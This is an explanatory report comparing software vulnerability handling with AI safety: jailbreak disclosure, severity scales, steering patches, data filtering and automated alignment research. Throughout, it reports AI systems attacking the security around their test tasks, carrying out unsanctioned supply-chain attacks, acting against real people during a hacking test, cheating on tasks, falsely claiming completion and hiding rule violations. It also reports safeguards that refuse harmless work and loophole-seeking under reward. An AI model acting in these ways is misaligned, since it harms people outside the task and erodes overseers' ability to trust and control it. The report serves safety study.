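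Whether the jailbreak justified this is disputed. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It argued that if every company had to recall models over such a narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially stop. CNAS reports that the administration described the source as a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic has an obvious interest in the dispute. Its claim is more specific because it names the models it tested, but the public cannot repeat the test without Amazon's report.

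Anthropic does not say when Amazon's researchers discovered the jailbreak, so the exact time to fix is unknown. It was at most 22 days if they found the jailbreak after the release. The new filter reached users 19 days after the suspension, similar to the 16 to 26 days that Chrome's developers took to fix flaws reported by AI systems. Vendors in the Zero Day Initiative's records took a median of 96 to 119 days. The time to install was zero because Anthropic runs the filter on its own service.

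However, this was one case, and few software vendors work under such pressure, with their product off the market until the government is satisfied. The suspension also ended users' exposure after three days, long before there was a fix, by taking the model away from everyone, including defenders. The Glasswing partners could not use Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, though they could still use Anthropic's other models.

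The new filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. This figure does not cover other techniques, including variations an attacker might try next. The filter also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. A good software patch usually has no such side effect. The filter is more like a version of Larkzip that rejects every file with a long name, which stops the attack but also blocks legitimate files.

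Anthropic had accepted this trade-off from the start. It set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that got slightly past them would reach only low-risk abilities. OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. Safeguards can therefore become more robust partly by refusing more legitimate work, and a fair comparison between generations should report both changes.

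### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

The dispute over Fable 5 was hard to settle partly because there was no agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed one for hacking, which it is developing with its Glasswing partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Four scores are added to give the level:

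| Score | A jailbreak scores higher if |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | It takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | It works for more kinds of attack and more targets |
| Ease of weaponisation | Attackers need less effort and skill to turn it into a working attack |
| Discoverability | Attackers can obtain it more easily, for example because it is public |

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. They may raise it, for instance, if the jailbreak has no quick fix or has already exposed a critical flaw in widely used software. If Anthropic is right that other models could do everything in Amazon's report, that jailbreak would be CJS-0.

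Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used Java software. The flaw became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover it that month, before any other tool could, would have given attackers a new and dangerous ability. A jailbreak that produces the same behaviour today scores zero, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

This makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond to one jailbreak, but it makes progress harder to measure, because the number of severe jailbreaks could fall either when safeguards improve or when dangerous abilities become available elsewhere. Suppose two new models can both find flaws that no other tool can, and attackers can easily jailbreak both. If reviewers treat each jailbroken model as an available tool when they rate the other, both jailbreaks score zero, even though attackers have gained a dangerous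 ability. To compare one year with another, researchers would also need to rate each jailbreak against a fixed baseline.

CNAS proposes slightly different criteria, including how long a task the jailbreak works for, from a single exchange to extended work as an agent. That criterion would have captured the difference between the hours and the days in AISI's test of Fable 5. Anthropic later reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which doesn't rule out less severe ones.

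### GPT-6 Astra and the model's own conduct

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's hacking jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%. The share that got through fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%, less than two months after GPT-5.6's release. OpenAI also found Astra significantly more robust in longer tasks.

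Astra was also much better at hacking. It was the first model to reach the highest level of hacking risk in OpenAI's safety framework, which means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. Whether safety kept pace therefore depends on how much more harm each successful jailbreak could do. Nobody has measured this, but if a jailbroken Astra could do ten times as much damage as a jailbroken GPT-5.6 Sol, the expected damage would double despite a fivefold fall in successful attempts.

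OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and initially planned to limit access for advanced security work to a small group of testers. Slowing the release of a capability is one way for safeguards to keep pace, but a comparison of growth rates would miss it.

Some of the new safety work examined how models behave without a malicious user. OpenAI built one test after an incident in which AI agents broke into another organisation's systems during a hacking evaluation. The test gives a model very hard tasks and checks whether it attacks the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of tests in the simulated environment, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but because the test was designed around a known failure, the result is less informative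 about failures nobody has anticipated.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning can help catch it deliberately doing badly on a test, but this technique may weaken as models improve. AISI warned in 2025 that more capable models might complete complicated tasks while writing down fewer of the steps, which would make this behavior harder to notice.

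## Whether lessons from software carry over to AI safety

The record of software security is a good guide to AI safety only if AI failures behave enough like vulnerabilities. That depends on four premises:

- People can find AI failures one by one and list them.
- A fix removes the failure.
- The fix reaches everyone who needs it.
- Defenders have time to act before a failure does serious harm.

Software meets these premises only partly. Some security fixes are incomplete, and many machines go months without the complete ones. AI failures therefore don't have to meet the premises perfectly for the lessons to carry over, but where they fall much further short than software does, the software record will make AI safety look easier than it is.

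### Finding AI failures

Jailbreaks are the AI failures that most resemble software vulnerabilities. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) catalogues them. The researchers gave eight open-weight models 15,314 harmful prompts from public collections, with the usual randomness in the models' answers turned off. An automatic filter flagged 6,380 of the 122,512 answers (about 5%) as real help with something harmful. The researchers ranked the flagged answers, checked the worst by hand and kept 50 for each model. Each entry names a model and gives an input and a demonstrated failure, much as a good vulnerability report does.

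However, the entries are less distinct than software flaws. Canesse and colleagues made 19 variants of each jailbreak for four of the models, for example by paraphrasing, translating or misspelling it. The unpatched models refused only 18 to 40% of the resulting harmful prompts. If 12 of the 19 variants of a jailbreak also work, it is unclear whether the model has one flaw or thirteen. Software developers can usually tell by looking at the faulty lines of code, but a model's behaviour depends on billions of parameters together.

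Failures in a model's own behavior are even harder to list. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that developers cannot safely put an advanced AI in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the results reveal about the real system. Software testing also shows only the flaws it happens to trigger. But a mathematical proof can rule out some classes of software flaw, and nobody has a comparable proof that a language model is honest.

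### Reporting them

Someone who finds a flaw also has to report it to someone who can fix it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and concluded that AI is "decades behind" software in flaw reporting. The reporting forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Many AI researchers did not know about the existing channels, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

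Flaws that several models share make this worse. Of the 309 different prompts in the PatchBench catalogue, 68 (22%) are listed as failures for at least two models. The true overlap is probably larger, since the catalogue keeps only 50 failures per model. Someone who finds a shared jailbreak has to report it to each developer separately, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. Shared code causes a similar problem in software, where patches for the same flaw can come out months apart in different programs.

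FLARE-AI is an open-source tool that addresses this with a single form. The form has six required questions, and the finder can send the report to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once. Following Longpre and others (2025), it accepts every kind of flaw, whether or not an attacker is involved or anyone has been harmed.

Adoption has started. CERT/CC, MITRE, Hugging Face and several AI developers helped to shape FLARE-AI, and some partners have committed to receiving its reports. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already take vulnerability reports through their own programmes, and the EU's AI Act is beginning to require incident reports for high-risk systems. In September 2025, AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published their thoughts on adapting vulnerability disclosure to AI safeguards. Longpre and colleagues tried early versions of FLARE-AI with security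 researchers but had not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally. This avoids creating a collection of unpatched flaws that someone could steal, but it also means the tool will not by itself produce a dated public record like the CVE list. The databases that receive the reports could produce one.

### What a fix does to a model

A programmer who adds the missing length check to Larkzip removes the cause of the flaw and leaves the rest of the program alone. To see whether a jailbreak fix can be as precise, Canesse and colleagues tested four forms of activation steering. As a model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of internal numbers. Steering adds a pattern associated with refusal to those numbers, without changing the model's parameters. The four methods differ in when they do this:

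- AST steers on every prompt.
- CAST steers only when the internal numbers match a certain pattern.
- AdaSteer varies the strength with how harmful the prompt appears to be.
- AlphaSteer learns adjustments intended to leave harmless prompts alone.

For each jailbreak, the researchers tested the patched model on the original prompt, the 19 harmful variants and 10 harmless prompts with similar wording or structure. If the jailbreak asked how to silence a pistol, a harmless neighbour might ask how museums preserve old pistols. They also ran MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge. These are five of the sixteen combinations of model and method:

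| Model and method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbours answered | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, AlphaSteer | 40% → 93% | 99% → 94% | −4.9 points |
| Llama 8B, CAST | 31% → 82% | 97% → 71% | −0.1 |
| Gemma 4B, CAST | 18% → 59% | 99% → 77% | −0.5 |
| Gemma 4B, AdaSteer | 18% → 88% | 99% → 87% | −4.0 |
| Gemma 4B, AST | 18% → 87% | 99% → 28% | −17.2 |

All sixteen combinations blocked more harmful prompts and refused more harmless ones. These side effects ranged from slight to severe, and MMLU, the general test, predicted them poorly. CAST barely changed Llama's MMLU score but made the model refuse another quarter of the neighbouring harmless prompts.

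Even a modest side effect matters when harmless prompts are far more common than harmful ones. Suppose people send Llama 10,000 prompts of this kind and 100 of them are harmful. Based on the figures above, CAST would make Llama refuse about 50 more harmful prompts and about 2,600 more harmless ones.

These results come from small models and one family of methods. Large developers mostly use retraining and separate filters, which may be more precise, although the filter that Anthropic added to Fable 5 also flagged more harmless requests. Software patches can have side effects too, and some of the AI-written ones in 1Password's study changed how the program behaved. But a reviewer can often see why a patch is wrong by reading it, whereas the side effects of steering show up only when someone tests the right prompts.

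A fix can also miss related misbehaviour. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra never attacked the security systems around its test tasks, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol often had. Four weeks later, AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. The tests covered different situations, so both results can be right. If they are, the improvement in one kind of misconduct did not extend to a closely related one.

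### Loopholes that outlast their patches

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, simulated a long contest between patches and the search for ways around them. They built 72 sets of rules, such as an airline's ticket conditions or a country's patent law, and trained a language model on each in repeated rounds:

1. The model reads the rules and how it will earn points, for example by saving money on a flight.
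2. It proposes plans, and a second model simulates what would happen and awards the points.
3. Training makes the model more likely to produce plans like the ones that scored well.
4. When a plan exploits a loophole, the system adds a rule against it, and the next round begins.

Nobody told the model to look for loopholes. Of the 72 sets of rules, 32 came from real regulations, with regulators' later fixes removed. Training led the model to loopholes matching 61% of those fixes.

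The researchers then extended training from 10 to 100 rounds in five of the simulations, and the model kept finding new loopholes until the end. Many later plans kept the same underlying trick but reworded it to fit the new rules. Liu and colleagues explain that the patches banned particular moves without changing what earned points. Making penalties up to 20 times larger delayed the first loophole but had little effect on how many the model found overall.

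Scores peaked early in most of the five simulations, and many later loopholes earned less than the early ones. Patching may therefore have reduced the gains from cheating even though it never stopped the cheating, which could count as success by the bounded-harm measure.

The experiment is indirect evidence about AI safeguards, because the loopholes were in simulated social rules and language models ran the simulation and did much of the judging. It applies most directly to a developer that rewards a model for some measurable result and adds prohibitions as problems appear. Real institutions also have difficulty closing loopholes. A US law closed one loophole in drug patents in 2003, a Supreme Court decision restricted another in 2013, and bills against others were still pending in 2026.

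### Getting the fix to users

AI developers can update a hosted model for everyone at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Most software makers lack this advantage, and even silent software updates take weeks to reach half of machines.

A released open-weight model is at the other extreme, because nobody can recall the copies. The Ollama servers showed that some people rarely update the software around such models, but the main problem is incentives. A hospital that installs the Larkzip fix protects itself, whereas safeguards against misuse protect other people from whoever is running the model. A fix to an open-weight model would stop a criminal from misusing it only if the criminal installed the fix, and a criminal whose copy writes good exploits has a strong reason not to.

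Even if a criminal has a copy of an AI model, defenders can still repair the software it might attack. A copy that doesn't change can find only some of the flaws in a program, so it becomes less useful if defenders use the same model to find those flaws and users install the fixes. Defense is much harder if the model helps with biological weapons, because no software update can protect the victims.

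### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Memory-safe languages prevent a class of software flaws. The closest counterpart for AI is probably to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it and a jailbreak can't extract it.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this with text related to biological threats. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models and found no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to undo the protection by fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on chosen data. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or found with a search tool.

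In October 2026, AISI published a test of the same idea on protein language models, which learn patterns in the chemical sequences of proteins much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, some on all the data and some without viral proteins. One test compared the models' predictions of how mutations affect a protein with laboratory measurements. As the models grew from the smallest size to the largest, this correlation rose as follows:

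| Proteins tested | All training data | Viral proteins removed |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | +0.196 | +0.071 |
| Other | +0.232 | +0.231 |

The filter therefore removed almost two thirds of the improvement on viral proteins and almost none of the improvement on other proteins. Most of the effect came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. In the largest model, the correlation for the family that includes influenza fell by only 0.018.

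Fine-tuning on the missing viral proteins restored nearly all the lost ability. The amounts of computing needed for full recovery on a basic test, predicting hidden parts of viral proteins, are shown below. The costs for the two smaller models are calculated from the researchers' price for the largest.

| Parameters | Computing needed (billion billion operations) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | About $1 |
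| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $13–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 |

The cost of undoing the filter rises faster than the size of the model. If that trend continued, it would reach tens of thousands of dollars for a model 100 times larger than the biggest one tested. That is a long extrapolation from three model sizes, but even this cost would not stop a well-funded group. For the language models of 2025, Maiwald and colleagues estimate a cost of less than $100, assuming that the attacker has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a model.

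AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) calls filtering effective and selective "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Rust's protection lasts because an attacker cannot rewrite the program on the victim's machine, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it. Filtering therefore stops only people who lack the data or skill to do so. Most data on viral proteins is public, but Maiwald and colleagues suggest that restricting access to the most dangerous data could help. The tests measured performance on viral proteins in general, not the ability to cause harm.

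Filtering should last longer in hosted models, where the developer controls any further training, but it would also hinder legitimate work on vaccines. Maiwald and colleagues mention a technique that might avoid this problem by concentrating the dangerous knowledge in a small part of the model during training. The developer could then offer the complete model to trusted users and remove that part for everyone else. AISI says that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have reported looking into data filtering, but how well their methods work is not public.

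Filtering training data is also better suited to removing dangerous knowledge than to preventing dangerous conduct, such as lying. Lies are common in ordinary writing, and a model that had never seen one would probably be bad at recognising them.

### Failures that allow no second attempt

Computer security has improved largely by learning from failures that people survived. Some AI failures might not allow this, because a sufficiently capable system that pursued its own aims could do irreversible damage before anyone corrected it. It might also hide those aims from testers, whereas a software vulnerability doesn't behave differently when someone is testing for it.

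Bowkis and colleagues argue that the danger exists even if no AI hides anything. Developers hope to use AI agents to research whether the next generation of models is safe. Much of this research involves judgements that people make badly, so errors could go unnoticed. Physicists once believed that an ether carries light, but experiments eventually proved them wrong, and the mistake did little harm in the meantime. Developers who wrongly believe an advanced AI is safe could discover their mistake by deploying a dangerous system.

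A large number of reassuring studies may not help much if they share an assumption. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is

0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001, or about 1 in 10 million

If all ten studies depend on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, there is at least a 5% chance that all ten are flawed. Studies by copies of the same AI model are especially likely to share such weaknesses.

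The reply is that AI failures so far have been gradual and observable. Bowkis and colleagues themselves say that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch because the models state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. They cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of them. These rates are high, but developers measured and published them.

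A more serious case also followed the pattern of ordinary security incidents. During a hacking test, AI agents that AISI had given internet access took sustained action against real people. AISI disclosed this in August 2026 and paused its riskiest hacking tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI then restricted internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs its tests. By 1 October it could resume most of the paused tests. Restricting what an agent can reach is the same approach as Chrome's Site Isolation, and it works even if nobody understands why the agent misbehaved.

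Observed incidents cannot show how many failures nobody has noticed. Nobody had previously recognised most of the zero-day vulnerabilities that Bilge and Dumitras found as zero-days. People survived those attacks, so a hidden failure need not be catastrophic. But a hidden failure can do more harm as systems become more capable and people give them more access. The incidents of 2026 are therefore decent evidence that developers can learn from the failures of similar models, but much weaker evidence about far more capable systems.

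### Whether AI speeds up safety research too

Altman suggested in 2023 that better models also improve safety research. If so, advances in capabilities would help solve some of the safety problems they create. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide some of the best evidence for this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, jailbreaks and a tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, testing their methods on small open-weight models.

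The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A rise from 0.60 to 0.80 gives 0.5. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks. This mean is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so improving only one was not enough.

The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven failures for which human researchers had proposed methods, the agents beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. But the comparison was uneven, because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after a test, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.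 Chen and colleagues also caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, and others hid rule violations, such as using benchmark data.

All ten failures already had good benchmarks, which much safety research lacks. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) makes the general objection that AI could accelerate both capability and safety research, but safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure. A capability researcher can train a model, look at its test score and try again.

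A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose AI makes measurable work ten times faster and does not help with the rest, and that 90% of capability research and 50% of safety research is measurable. The time that each then needs, as a fraction of the original, is

capability: 0.9 / 10 + 0.1 = 0.19, or 5.3 times faster

safety: 0.5 / 10 + 0.5 = 0.55, or 1.8 times faster

Both fields would benefit from the same tools, but capabilities would gain about three times as much. The percentages are invented. A forum essay, *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, attempts a real estimate. It rates five areas of safety research and five of capability research on seven factors, with higher scores for work that AI should speed up sooner. Capability research averages 6.45 and safety research 5.21. The ratings combine one person's judgement after about a week's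 work with those of several chatbots, so the exact numbers mean little, but the averages for two of the factors show where the disagreement lies:

| Factor | Safety research | Capability research |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of feedback | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Limited by labour more than by computing power | 8.1 | 4.5 |

Capability research gets much clearer feedback than safety research, but safety research depends less on scarce computing power, so a large supply of AI researchers could help it more. A commenter on the essay adds that capability research's feedback advantage may shrink. Once models can do a week's work, researchers will need week-long tasks to see whether a new model is better, while many safety experiments can still use short tasks.

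The essay also suggests giving safety researchers a head start, for example by using each new model only for safety research for its first month. Anthropic's 14-day wait before capabilities research would be a shorter version of this if its safety researchers use the model in the meantime.
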